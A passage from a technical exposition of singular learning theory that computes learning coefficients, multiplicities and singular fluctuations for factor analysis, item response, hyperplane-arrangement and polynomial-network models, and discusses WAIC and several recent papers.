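With one factor, each a_i is a single number. If the true variables are uncorrelated, the remaining conditions are a_ia_j = 0, and the ideal is already monomial. The exponents in each generator add up to 2, so the diagonal enters the Newton polyhedron at t = 2/p. For p ≥ 3, the entry point lies inside a face of codimension 1. The loadings then contribute p/4, which gives λ = 3p/4 and m = 1.

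This value belongs to the solution where all loadings are zero. The local values at the other kinds of solution follow from the same conditions:

| Non-zero loadings | True distribution | λ | m | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | uncorrelated variables | 3p/4 | 1 | p |
| one | uncorrelated variables | p − 1/2 | 1 | 2p − 1 |
| two | one correlated pair | p − 1/2 | 1 | 2p − 1 |
| three or more | several correlated pairs | p | 1 | 2p |

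The model is singular in the first three rows. Two non-zero loadings produce a single correlation, which determines their product but not the loadings themselves. For p = 3 and σ₁₂ = 1, this is the example above with xy − 1 and z. With three non-zero loadings, the correlations determine all of them up to a common sign.

At both kinds of solution in the middle two rows, K is a sum of 2p − 1 squares in suitable coordinates, so all invariants of its germ agree, not just the numbers shown. However, the factor explains a correlation in one case, while in the other it affects only one variable and is indistinguishable from that variable's noise.

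For several factors, suppose that the true distribution comes from a typical model with r ≤ k factors. The formula is

λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4, with m = 1.

An equivalent form is d_r/2 + (p − r)(k − r)/4, where d_r = (r + 1)p − r(r − 1)/2 is the dimension of the r-factor model. Here (p − r)(k − r) is the number of spare loadings left after rotations of the factors remove the redundant ones. Each contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2 because it affects the covariances only through products with other spare loadings.

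For a three-factor model of ten variables, the learning coefficient λ is 12.5, 14.5, 16.5 or 18.5 when the true distribution has 0, 1, 2 or 3 factors, respectively. The penalty in the ordinary Bayesian information criterion is 18.5 log n in every case. Drton and Plummer's singular version, sBIC, can use the correct values, and an R package already implements it with them.

The formula can fail when the k-factor model has more dimensions than a covariance matrix has free entries, p(p + 1)/2. For p = 3, k = 2 and r = 1 it gives 3.5, but Drton and colleagues calculate the exact value as 3. Within this limit, they prove that the formula is exact for r = 0, r = 1 and r = k by separate arguments. Their proof for all r writes the difference between each noise variance and its true value as a square, so it covers only variances at or above the true ones. For r from 2 to k − 1, the formula is probably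 exact too, but it is safer to treat it as an upper bound, which they prove another way.

### Item response models

Item response theory models the answers that people give to test questions. In its two-parameter logistic model, respondent i with ability θ_i answers item j correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))),

where b_j is the item's difficulty and a_j, its discrimination, says how sharply the item separates able respondents from weak ones. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, treat all three kinds of quantity as unknown parameters and find λ and m for every true distribution within the model. There are M items and N respondents, and fixing θ₁ = 0 removes a redundant shift.

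K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in a_j(θ_i − b_j), so the conditions are again polynomials. For N ≥ 2 the results are:

| True answers | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| The probability varies between respondents on V ≥ 1 items | (M + N − 2 + V)/2 | 1 |
| No item varies, and R ≥ 1 items have a probability other than 1/2 | (M + N − 1)/2 | M − R + 1 |
| Every probability is 1/2 | M/2 | 1 |

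In the second row, λ does not depend on R, and only m varies with the true distribution. With 20 items and 10 respondents, λ is 14.5 and m ranges from 1 to 20. At n = 1,000, the term (m − 1) log log n can reach 37, compared with 100 for λ log n.

The logarithm has the same source as in reduced-rank regression. An item that everyone answers correctly half the time may have no discrimination, or its difficulty may equal everyone's ability. If both hold, the item's part of K is a crossing, a_j²b_j², which adds 1/2 to λ and 1 to m but nothing to the Hessian rank. Suzuki and colleagues show that at every solution

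λ = (Hessian rank + S)/2,

where S counts the items for which both reasons hold. Solutions for the same truth in the second row can therefore share λ and differ in both m and the rank. If only one reason holds for each such item, the rank is the same whichever it is, and K is a sum of M + N − 1 squares in suitable coordinates. No invariant of the germ can then tell a useless question from one pitched exactly at everyone's level.

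The pair (λ, m) is also the same for some truths that a test designer would want to distinguish. It equals ((M + N − 1)/2, 1) when exactly one item varies between respondents, and also when no item varies and no probability is 1/2.

These formulas apply when M and N stay fixed and n counts independent copies of the entire table of answers. In practice, a larger sample usually means more respondents, which adds parameters, so the results do not carry over directly.

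### Hyperplane arrangements

Some losses are the square of a product of linear functions,

K = f², with f = L₁^(s₁) ⋯ L_n^(s_n).

The zero set is then an arrangement of hyperplanes through the origin. A chain of single weights gives such a loss when the true function is zero, even if its layers share parameters. For example, layers with weights x, x and y multiply the input by x²y.

Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, find λ and m from the way the hyperplanes intersect. Let W be one of the hyperplanes or an intersection of several, and let s(W) be the sum of the exponents s_i of all the hyperplanes that contain W. In the convention for K used here,

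λ = the smallest value of codim(W) / (2s(W)),

and m is the largest number of sets W that attain this minimum and lie one inside another.

The formula comes from blowing up the intersections in order of dimension, starting with the smallest. Blowing up W gives 2k = 2s(W) and h = codim(W) − 1, which yield the ratio above. Two of the resulting exceptional sets meet only if one of the original intersections contains the other, so m counts nested sets.

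Take the four lines

K = x²y²(x + y)²(x − y)².

Each line has codimension 1 and s = 1, so its ratio is 1/2. The origin has codimension 2 and lies on all four lines, so its ratio is 2/8 = 1/4. Only the origin attains the minimum, which gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1. This agrees with the earlier value of 1/p for p distinct lines through a point.

The loss x⁴y² has the same pair:

| K | Ratios of the lines | Ratio of the origin | λ | m |
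|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y²(x + y)²(x − y)² | 1/2 for each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| x⁴y² | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| x²y² | 1/2 for each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

In the first row, λ = 1/4 only at the origin, whereas in the second it is 1/4 along the entire line x = 0. If both rows are read as chains of weights, the first network's posterior concentrates where all four layers are zero, and the second's concentrates where the shared weight x is zero, with y free. Within a square of half-width δ, the area where K ≤ ε is about 8√δ · ε^(1/4) for x⁴y², but for the four lines it does not depend on δ to leading order.

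Replacing x − y by x − 2y in the first loss moves one line but doesn't change λ, m, the order or the number of tangent lines. However, no smooth change of coordinates turns one arrangement into the other, because four lines through a point have a cross-ratio, which is computed from their slopes and preserved by linear maps. Varying the fourth line gives infinitely many different germs with the same λ and m.

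In three dimensions, hyperplanes that don't affect λ by themselves can still raise the multiplicity m. Kosta and Windisch use the function f = xy²z²(x + y + z). For K = f², the planes y = 0 and z = 0 have ratio 1/4, and so does the line where they meet. Away from the origin, m is 2 along this line. The planes x = 0 and x + y + z = 0 have ratio 1/2, which is too high to affect λ by themselves, but they pass through the origin and lower its ratio to 3/12 = 1/4. The origin, the line and either of the planes y = 0 and z = 0 are nested and all have ratio 1/4, so m is 3 at the origin.

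The calculation requires only linear algebra. On this example, Kosta and Windisch's program took 24 milliseconds on a laptop, while a general program that computes only the complex threshold took 4.7 seconds.

### Why the ideal gives no value for the singular fluctuation

The ideal determines K only up to comparable functions, which is enough to determine λ and m. The singular fluctuation ν, which comes from a posterior variance, also depends on the random part of the training loss, in particular on its correlation between different parameters, about which the ideal contains no information.

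Not even K determines ν. Consider two regression models with independent standard normal inputs x₁ and x₂, unit noise and a true function of zero:

- ax₁, with a second parameter b that has no effect;
- a(x₁ cos b + x₂ sin b).

Both models have K = a²/2, so the ideal consists of the multiples of a, λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The first is an ordinary regression with one coefficient and has ν = 1/2. In the second, the posterior gives more weight to values of b whose direction fits the noise better. With uniform priors on a and b, this is a regression with two coefficients in polar coordinates, and averaging the posterior variance over the noise gives ν ≈ 0.70.

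### Where exact values stop

Suzuki and colleagues note that explicit formulas exist for only a few models. Their own result does not cover the three-parameter logistic model, which allows for guessing and may have further singularities. Drton and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute a resolution for statistical problems of practical size, so each exact result has relied on special structure in the conditions.

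Networks with common activation functions have less of it. Consider two tanh units with one input,

b₁ tanh(a₁x) + b₂ tanh(a₂x),

and a true function of zero. Expanding in powers of x gives infinitely many conditions, but near a₁ = a₂ = 0 the first two generate the rest:

b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = 0 and b₁a₁³ + b₂a₂³ = 0.

The Newton polyhedron at the origin gives the upper bound λ ≤ 1, which is too high. Where a₁ = a₂ = 0 and the output weights are non-zero and of different sizes, the first condition can serve as a coordinate s, and K is comparable to s² + a₁⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Such points lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so λ is at most 2/3 at the origin too. The polyhedron's bound is weaker because it depends only on which monomials occur and doesn't account for the possible cancellation between b₁a₁ and b₂a₂.

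As a network gets wider, this kind of cancellation can involve more units. No exact value of λ or m appears to be known for tanh, ReLU or GELU networks of realistic width with many inputs and a true function that uses many of the units. The local λ at any solution where it can be calculated is an upper bound on the global λ. The general lower bound, half the Hessian rank, can be very weak. For example, it is zero at the origin of the two-unit network.

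## The singular fluctuation in models where it is known

The singular fluctuation ν depends on how the posterior responds to noise in the dataset. Few exact values of ν are known, but in some simple models it can differ between solutions with the same λ and m.

As w varies over the posterior, the log-likelihood log p(X_i | w) of each data point varies too. The functional variance adds up these variations:

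Vₙ = Σ Var_w[log p(X_i | w)], summed over the n data points.

ν is half the limit of its expected value as n grows.

### The gap between generalisation and training loss

Suppose that one predicts by averaging p(x | w) over the posterior. Let Gₙ be the expected loss of this prediction on new data, Tₙ its average loss on the training data, and L₀ the loss of the true distribution itself. To order 1/n,

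E[Gₙ] = L₀ + λ/n and E[Tₙ] = L₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n.

The expected gap is therefore 2ν/n, whatever λ is. Predicting instead with a single parameter drawn from the posterior gives expected losses of L₀ + (λ + ν)/n on new data and L₀ + (λ − ν)/n on the training data. Averaging over the posterior lowers both losses by ν/n.

The functional variance can be computed from samples of the posterior, which leads to the widely applicable information criterion:

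WAIC = Tₙ + Vₙ/n.

The expected value of WAIC equals that of Gₙ up to terms smaller than 1/n. A statistician can use WAIC to compare models without knowing λ, ν or the true distribution. In a regular model that contains the truth, Vₙ tends to the number of parameters d, and the correction becomes d/n, as in the Akaike criterion. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from all the others, agrees with WAIC to the same order. According to Watanabe's 2024 review, cross-validation in regression needs the inputs to be independent, whereas WAIC needs only the outputs to be independent given the inputs, but relies on n being large.

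### A test on reduced-rank regression

In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (first released in 2007), Watanabe (2018) tested the criterion on reduced-rank regression with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and a true map of rank 3. He drew 25 datasets of n = 500 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and fitted models with 1 to 6 hidden units. For each fit, he took 2,000 samples from the posterior, 200 steps apart. The table gives averages over the datasets, measured relative to the loss of the true distribution.

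| Hidden units | Theory, λ/n | Measured generalisation error | Measured WAIC | Sum of the two measured values | 2λ/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6.215 | 6.214 | | |
| 2 | none | 3.013 | 2.994 | | |
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 | 0.0251 | 0.0536 | 0.0540 |
| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 | 0.0272 | 0.0580 | 0.0600 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 | 0.0302 | 0.0632 | 0.0640 |
| 6 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 | 0.0314 | 0.0664 | 0.0680 |

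With one or two hidden units, the model cannot represent the true map, so there is no theoretical value, but WAIC is still close to the generalisation error. With three or more hidden units, the measured errors exceed λ/n by about 0.001, which is less than their standard error. The average WAIC is lowest at three hidden units, the true rank.

WAIC is about 0.003 below the generalisation error in each of the last four rows. A theorem in the same paper shows that WAIC and the generalisation error, each measured relative to the true distribution's loss on the same data, add up to 2λ/n on every large dataset, with an error smaller than 1/n. Noise that makes the model generalise badly therefore also makes WAIC look good. In the table, the sums are within 4 per cent of 2λ/n, although each quantity varies by 20 to 30 per cent between datasets.

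The experiment confirms the relation between WAIC and generalisation but does not measure ν, which would require the training loss or the functional variance separately. Watanabe reports neither. For three hidden units, the theory gives ν = λ = 13.5, because the model is regular once we remove the redundant changes of basis.

### Where ν comes from

Watanabe's four-step derivation starts from the log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log [q(x) / p(x | w)], whose average over x is K(w).

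1. **Resolve K.** In the new coordinates K is a monomial u^(2k), shorthand for the product of the powers u_j^(2k_j). The ratio f then factors as a(x, u) u^k, where a is analytic in u. On the zero set, the average of a² over x is 2.
2. **Separate the noise.** The sum of f over the data is n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u), where ξₙ collects the random part. As n grows, ξₙ approaches a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. On the zero set, the covariance of ξ(u) and ξ(v) is the average of a(x, u) a(x, v) over x.
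3. **Rescale.** Put t = n u^(2k). The coordinates that attain the smallest ratio (h + 1)/(2k) combine into t, and the other coordinates, y, give the position on the zero set of the resolved K. The posterior density approaches

   t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(y)),

   times a weight in y that comes from the prior and the Jacobian.
4. **Take the variance.** The log-likelihood of a data point x now varies as a(x, y)√(t/n). Summing the variances over n points, averaging over datasets and halving gives

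   ν = ½ E_ξ E_x Var[a(x, y)√t],

   where the variance is over the posterior of t and y.

Two integrations by parts make the result easier to read. Write ⟨ ⟩ for a posterior average. The first, over t, shows that 2⟨t⟩ − ⟨√t ξ(y)⟩ = 2λ for every ξ. The second, over the Gaussian noise, shows that

2ν = E⟨√t ξ(y)⟩.

The term √t ξ(y) is the part of the log-likelihood that comes from noise in the data. Half of its expected value is ν, so ν measures how much extra weight the posterior gives to parameters that happen to fit the noise.

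A regular model with d parameters has coordinates v in which nK = |v|²/2. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−|v|²/2 + v·z), where z is a vector of d independent standard normal variables that depend on the data. The posterior is therefore normal, with mean z and variance 1 in each direction. Each direction adds 1 to the functional variance, so ν = d/2. In the notation above, t = |v|²/2 and y is the direction of v. The density of t contains the factor t^(d/2 − 1), so λ = d/2 as well.

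### What ν depends on besides K

K determines the exponent of t and the variance of ξ at each point, but not the correlations between ξ at different points. These correlations are why ν differs between the previous section's two regressions with K = a²/2. For ax₁, ξ is the same for every value of the unused parameter b, and ν = 1/2. For a(x₁ cos b + x₂ sin b), the covariance of ξ at b and b′ is 2 cos(b − b′) when a is positive, and ν is 0.70.

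The second regression also shows that ν can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If b is restricted to a short interval, cos(b − b′) stays near 1 and ν falls towards 1/2. ν also depends on the prior, because the prior's density along the zero set is part of the weight on y. λ and m do not change with either, as long as the prior is smooth and positive. Defining a local ν therefore requires stating the neighbourhood and prior, or taking a limit in which the neighbourhood shrinks.

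Even in a regular model, K fixes ν only if the model contains the true distribution. Otherwise, with K measured from the lowest attainable loss,

ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹),

where J is the Hessian of K and I is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself. Take a linear regression that assumes noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 2. K and J do not change, but the gradients are larger and I = 2J. ν is then d instead of d/2, while λ is still d/2.

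### Quasi-regular models

Yamada and Watanabe (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, which dates from 2011, found what they describe as the first exact values of ν for singular models. They divide the d parameters into g groups that share no parameter, and let u_j be the product of the parameters in group j. The model is quasi-regular if K is comparable to

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_g².

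Then

λ = ν = g/2 and m = d − g + 1.

Their first example is the regression ax² + b tanh(cx) with a true function of zero. The groups are {a} and {b, c}, because K is comparable to a² + (bc)². This gives g = 2 and d = 3, so λ = ν = 1 and m = 2. Their largest example has four terms:

a₁ sin(b₁x) + a₂x sin(b₂x) + a₃ sin(b₃y) + a₄y sin(b₄y).

With g = 4 and d = 8, λ = ν = 2 and m = 5.

The proof shows that the products u_j behave like the parameters of a regular model. Near the zero set, the log-likelihood ratio depends on the parameters only through these products, and the functions of the data that they multiply are linearly independent. If a and b have a uniform prior, the prior density of u = ab near zero is proportional to log(1/|u|). The posterior concentrates on values of order 1/√n, and substituting u = v/√n makes the prior density proportional to ½ log n − log|v|. For large n the first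 term dominates, and it does not depend on v, so the posterior of v approaches that of a regular parameter with a flat prior. The convergence is slow, since ½ log n is still only 6.9 at n = 10⁶.

The line and the crossing are both quasi-regular with g = 1, so ν = 1/2 for both, and only m distinguishes them. A chain of L single weights whose true function is zero also has λ = ν = 1/2 for every L, and within this class ν gives no information beyond λ.

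These results apply to Bayesian prediction. Yamada and Watanabe point out that, under maximum likelihood, a singular model has a far smaller training error and a far larger generalisation error than a regular one, and that this is also true of quasi-regular models.

Replacing ax² with ax in the first example gives ax + b tanh(cx), which is outside the class. For small c, tanh(cx) is nearly proportional to x, so the two terms can nearly cancel. K is then comparable to (a + bc)² + b²c⁶, which is not a sum of squares of separate products.

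### A single slow direction

*Dead Directions*, a single-author 2026 preprint, considers models with a uniform prior in which K grows from zero like s^(2k) along one direction. It claims that ν then depends only on the order k.

A regression shows why this is plausible. Let the model be s^k e(x) with noise of variance 1, where e is a fixed function whose square has mean 1, and let the true function be zero. Put v = √n s^k. A uniform prior on s gives v a density proportional to |v|^(1/k − 1), so the posterior is proportional to

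|v|^(1/k − 1) exp(−v²/2 + vz),

with z a standard normal number that depends on the data. The functional variance tends to the posterior variance of v, so ν is half of this variance averaged over z. If we multiply e by a constant, a rescaling of s removes the constant, and for large n only k matters.

| Order k | λ = 1/(2k) | ν | Possible values of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | all |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.17 | v ≥ 0 |
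| 3 | 1/6 | 0.28 | all |

As k increases, λ falls steadily, but ν goes down and then up. At k = 2 the coefficient s² cannot be negative. When the noise favours a negative coefficient, the posterior stays close to zero and varies little. At k = 3 both signs are possible. The prior is concentrated near v = 0, and when the noise is strong the posterior is divided between zero and a value that fits the noise. This makes the variance large, so ν exceeds λ.

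The preprint gives ν ≈ 0.173 for k = 2, which agrees with the integral above. Its simulations for this case use a mixture of two normal components when the true distribution is a single normal, and the direction of order 2 moves the components apart. For four mixture weights, the estimates of ν lie between 0.106 and 0.112, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. The estimates agree with each other, as the claim requires, but all four are nearly two standard errors below 0.173. For k = 3 the simulation gives 0.274, close to the integral.

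The values in the table can also be combined to find λ and ν for other models. In ax + b tanh(cx), the combination a + bc is a regular parameter and contributes 1/2 to both λ and ν. Typical solutions have c = 0 and b ≠ 0, where bc³ acts as a single direction of order 3. The totals are λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and ν ≈ 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78. The contributions to ν add here because a shift in the regular parameter removes any correlation between the two responses. Without such a shift, contributions to ν add only if the responses are uncorrelated, while contributions to λ add as long as the parameters are separate.

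### Equal λ and m, different ν

Many pairs of models have the same λ and m but different ν. In the table, the true function is zero, the noise has variance 1, and the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent and standard normal. The values 1/2 and 1 are exact, and the others come from integrating the limiting posterior numerically.

| Model | λ | m | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba²x², near a = 0, b = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.17 |
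| ba²x², near a = b = 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| (a² + b²)x₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| a²x₁ + b²x₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| ax₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a(x₁ cos b + x₂ sin b) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| a³x₁ + b³x₂ + c³x₃ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| ax² + b tanh(cx) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear network with 2 inputs, 1 hidden unit and 2 outputs | 1 | 2 | 1.38 |

The five models with λ = 1/2 all have expected generalisation loss L₀ + 1/(2n). Their expected training loss ranges from L₀ + 0.1/n for (a² + b²)x₁ to L₀ − 1.2/n for the model with three cubes, so training loss underestimates generalisation loss by different amounts on average.

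These differences come from the geometry of the set of functions each model can represent. In (a² + b²)x₁ the coefficient of x₁ cannot be negative, so the model can fit the noise on only one side of the truth. In a²x₁ + b²x₂ each coefficient has the same restriction, but the model can fit noise along two inputs. The linear network in the last row can represent exactly the 2 × 2 matrices of rank at most 1. Near zero these form a curved cone, and the posterior puts more weight on the parts of the cone that point towards the noise. With four or more hidden units, the network can produce every small matrix, and the prior density of the product is continuous and positive at zero. The network then behaves like an ordinary regression with four coefficients, and ν = λ = 2.

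The first two rows are the two solutions from the first section. Near a = 0, b = 1/2, the model can represent functions cx² only with c ≥ 0, so this solution is the one-sided case of order 2. Near the origin, c can have either sign. In any neighbourhood symmetric about the origin, the posterior of v = √n ba² is proportional to |v|^(−1/2) exp(−v²/2 + vz) over all real v, which makes ν twice as large as at the first solution.

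ν therefore detects a difference that λ and m miss, but the difference concerns which functions are within reach, and the computation may be the same.

The singular fluctuation ν also fails to distinguish some pairs of mechanisms. In reduced-rank regression with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, one solution has an active hidden unit with zero outgoing weights, and another has a dead hidden unit with a nonzero outgoing weight. A symmetry of K exchanges these solutions and transposes the map BA. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, transposing preserves all inner products between maps, so the covariance of ξ is the same at both solutions. If the neighbourhoods and priors also match under the symmetry, ν is the same too.

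A difference in ν does not determine which solution has more posterior mass, because ν does not appear in the λ log n or log log n terms of the free energy. But the noise process ξ affects the bounded random term, so the relative posterior mass of the two solutions in the first rows can shift by a factor that varies between datasets but does not grow with n.

### Singular fluctuation as a specific heat

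In physics, the specific heat of a system measures how its average energy responds to a change in temperature, and is proportional to the variance of the energy. Plummer (2026) proposes interpreting ν as a specific heat in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, a preprint from December 2025. The energy is the negative log-likelihood of the whole dataset. The temperature enters by raising the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, before multiplying by the prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference has β = 1. The larger β is, the more the posterior concentrates on the parameters that fit best.

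Plummer tested the idea at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2. One model was a mixture of two normal distributions, fitted to 200 points from an equal mixture with means −1 and 1. The other was a reduced-rank regression with 8 inputs, 6 outputs and rank 2, also with 200 points. In both, the estimate of ν fell smoothly as β increased. It fell together with the posterior variance of the share of points assigned to the first component in the mixture, and with the variance of a measure of effective rank in the regression. The gap between generalisation and training loss matched 2ν/n within the simulation error.

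However, Plummer's proposed identity mistakenly omits the covariances between data points. ν is half the sum of the variances of the individual log-likelihoods, while the specific heat is the variance of their sum. In a regular model at β = 1, the sum of the variances tends to d and the variance of the sum tends to d/2, so ν is d/2 but half the specific heat is d/4.

Watanabe's formulas give the correct relation. At inverse temperature β, the posterior average of the total training loss, relative to the true distribution, has the expected value λ/β − ν(β), where

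ν(β) = (β/2) lim E[Vₙ],

with the functional variance taken at that temperature. The variance of the energy is minus the derivative of this average with respect to β, so its expected value at β = 1 is

λ + ν′(1).

In regular and quasi-regular models, ν does not depend on β, and the specific heat equals λ. For a single direction of order 2, *Dead Directions* finds that ν rises from 0.157 at β = 1/2 to 0.193 at β = 2. The specific heat in this case is about 0.28, compared with λ = 0.25 and ν = 0.17. The specific heat corresponds more closely to λ than to ν.

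The simulations do not test the singular case either. The true mixture has two distinct components, and the fitted regression has exactly the true rank. Both models are regular at these truths, up to exchanging the components or changing the basis of the hidden units. For large n, the summed variance falls like 1/β in any regular model, so the smooth decline needs no special explanation. A mixture fitted to data from a single normal distribution would be a more informative test.

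The comparison with physics is useful as a statistical description, because ν measures a response of the posterior to the data, but it does not give ν a geometric meaning. Yano, Maeda and Yamamoto (2024), in *Statistical inference for quantum singular models*, extended WAIC to the estimation of quantum states and noted that the geometrical meaning of ν is "still unknown". The examples above give a partial answer for regression, where ν is smaller when the model can depart from the true function on only one side and larger when it can depart in any of many directions. No general formula for ν comparable to the smallest ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is known.

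## Polynomial networks: nodes and cusps in the space of functions

The singular fluctuation ν depends on which functions a model can reach from the truth. The set of all functions a model can represent is itself a geometric object, and its singular points need not be where λ drops. Networks that raise their hidden values to a power are convenient for studying this set because each function they compute is a polynomial with finitely many coefficients.

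### From weights to functions

A polynomial network with L layers of weights computes

f(x) = W_L σ(W_(L−1) σ(… σ(W₁x))),

where σ raises each hidden value to a fixed power r. The realisation map takes the weights to the coefficients of f, and its image is the set of functions that the network can compute. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, call this set the neuromanifold, although it often has singular points and so is not a manifold in the strict sense. For a linear network it consists of all matrices up to a certain rank. For the small network ba²x² it is the line of functions cx².

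So far we have used the tangent cone of the zero set, which contains the directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. The neuromanifold also has a tangent cone, which contains the directions in which the function itself can change. In the linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, the zero set for the zero map consists of the planes A = 0 and B = 0 in the four-dimensional weight space. These planes are also its tangent cone at zero weights. The neuromanifold is the three-dimensional curved cone of 2 × 2 matrices of rank at most 1 from the previous section, and it is its own tangent cone at the zero map.

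### Nodes and cusps

Two regressions with a single parameter t show the two main kinds of singular point:

- f = (t² − 1)x₁ + t(t² − 1)x₂ has a node.
- f = t²x₁ + t³x₂ has a cusp.

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let the noise have variance 1. Each function is a point in the plane of its two coefficients, and the neuromanifold is the curve this point traces as t varies. The curve with the node passes through the origin twice, at t = −1 and t = 1, in perpendicular directions. The curve with the cusp reaches the origin once, at t = 0, and reverses direction there.

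If the true function is zero, K is half the squared distance from the origin. Near t = 1, the node model has K ≈ 4(t − 1)², so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. These are the same values as at any smooth point of the curve, because each pass through the origin is smooth. The cusp model has K ≈ t⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. The plane cusp had λ = 5/12 earlier because there it was the zero set in parameter space, whereas here it is the set of functions.

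Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, defines nodes and cusps through the realisation map. A function is a cusp if, at some parameter that produces it, the rank of the map's derivative is less than the dimension of the neuromanifold. It is a node if the parameters that produce it form a disconnected set once we identify those that differ only by a symmetry of the network.

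Singular points can also come from weights that grow without limit. Two cubic hidden units can compute ((x + ty)³ − x³)/t, with output weights 1/t and −1/t. As t goes to 0, this function approaches 3x²y, which no two cubic units can compute exactly. This cannot happen if the weights are bounded.

These definitions concern the map, so a function can be a cusp even where the neuromanifold is smooth. For example, the functions of the network ba²x² form a straight line, but λ drops from 1/2 to 1/4 at the zero function because the derivative of the map vanishes at a = 0. A drop in λ therefore does not imply a singular point of the neuromanifold, and the node is a counterexample to the converse.

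### Why subnetworks are often singular

In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) call a choice of weights a subnetwork if some hidden neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero. It is redundant if its incoming weights are proportional to those of another neuron in its layer. In both cases a smaller network can compute the same function.

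A network with three inputs, two squaring hidden units and one output computes the quadratic forms of rank at most 2. These make up a five-dimensional subset of the six-dimensional space of quadratic forms in three variables. The function x₁² needs only one hidden unit, so the other can add a small multiple of the square of any linear combination of the inputs. Such squares span all six dimensions, so the tangent cone at x₁² is not a five-dimensional linear space, and x₁² is a singular point.

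The spare unit also lowers λ, because its outgoing weight is free when its incoming weights are zero, and vice versa. At x₁², the reduction used for linear networks gives λ = 2 and m = 2, compared with λ = 5/2 and m = 1 at a typical function. But a function computed by a subnetwork is not always a singular point of the neuromanifold. With two inputs instead of three, the same network can produce every quadratic form, so its neuromanifold is the whole space of quadratic forms and has no singular points.

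Kohn and colleagues prove that, for high powers, subnetworks are the only parameters where the rank of the derivative drops. Their theorem requires

r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

where D is the largest width after the input layer. Even for three layers of weights and a width of 2, this means a power above 36. They connect the result to learning by noting that λ is half the rank when the quadratic approximation to K is exact. At a subnetwork it usually isn't. In the example, the rank is 3 when all the weights of the spare unit are zero, but λ is 2, not 3/2. The rank alone can thus exaggerate how strongly the posterior favours a subnetwork.

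### Good parameters and Graziani's theorem

Subnetworks do not account for every singular point. Graziani calls a parameter full if every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows and no hidden neuron is inactive or redundant. A network with a full parameter still has symmetries. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a nonzero number c and divide its outgoing weights by c^r. Let d be the number of weights and s the dimension of the symmetry group, which for a fully connected network is the number of hidden neurons.

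A full parameter is good if the only first-order changes in the weights that leave the function unchanged are those due to the symmetries. Equivalently, the derivative of the realisation map has rank d − s. Checking this requires only computing the rank of one matrix.

In Graziani's statistical model, one observes the coefficients of f with Gaussian noise. The weights range over a bounded region on which the prior is positive, and the true function has a solution inside that region. The function must also not be a limit of functions that have non-full solutions. If every real parameter in the region that produces the function is good, then

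λ = (d − s)/2 and m = 1.

The proof uses the linear projection mentioned in the first section. Near a good parameter, the map's rank cannot exceed d − s, so it stays constant. The constant rank theorem then gives coordinates in which the map is a projection, so K is comparable to a sum of d − s squares.

A node has at least two such families of solutions. Each contributes an integral with a simple pole at −λ to the zeta function, and the sum of these integrals still has a simple pole there. So m stays at 1 at a node, although it was 2 where two lines of solutions crossed in parameter space.

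If instead some full parameter inside the region has a lower rank ρ, Graziani applies the earlier upper bound from the Hessian rank to the d − s directions that are not symmetries, and obtains

λ ≤ (d − s + ρ)/4,

which is less than (d − s)/2. Among functions without non-full solutions, λ therefore separates such cusps from typical functions but does not separate nodes from them.

### One function, two working networks

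Graziani's smallest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and two outputs, and it squares the values in both hidden layers. Its outputs are polynomials of degree four in the inputs x and y. The function in question is

f = ((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²).

The network can compute it in two ways:

| | Plain solution | Rotated solution |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, before squaring | x and y | x + y and x − y |
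| Second hidden layer, before squaring | x² + y² and x² − y² | x² + y² and 2xy |
| First output | (x² + y²)² | (x² + y²)² |
| Second output | (x² − y²)² | (x² + y²)² − (2xy)² |

There are no others. The squares of the two units in the second hidden layer must span the same space as the two outputs. Up to scale, this space contains only three squares: (x² + y²)², (x² − y²)² and (2xy)². Any two of them are candidates for the squares in the second layer. The remaining pair, x² − y² and 2xy, needs x + iy and x − iy in the first layer, which a network with real weights cannot compute.

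The network has 12 weights and four rescalings, and Graziani shows that all the solutions are good, so λ = (12 − 4)/2 = 4 and m = 1, as at a typical function. Near either solution, K is a sum of eight squares in suitable coordinates. The germs are therefore the same, as are the Hessian rank, the tangent cone of the zero set and the full data of a resolution.

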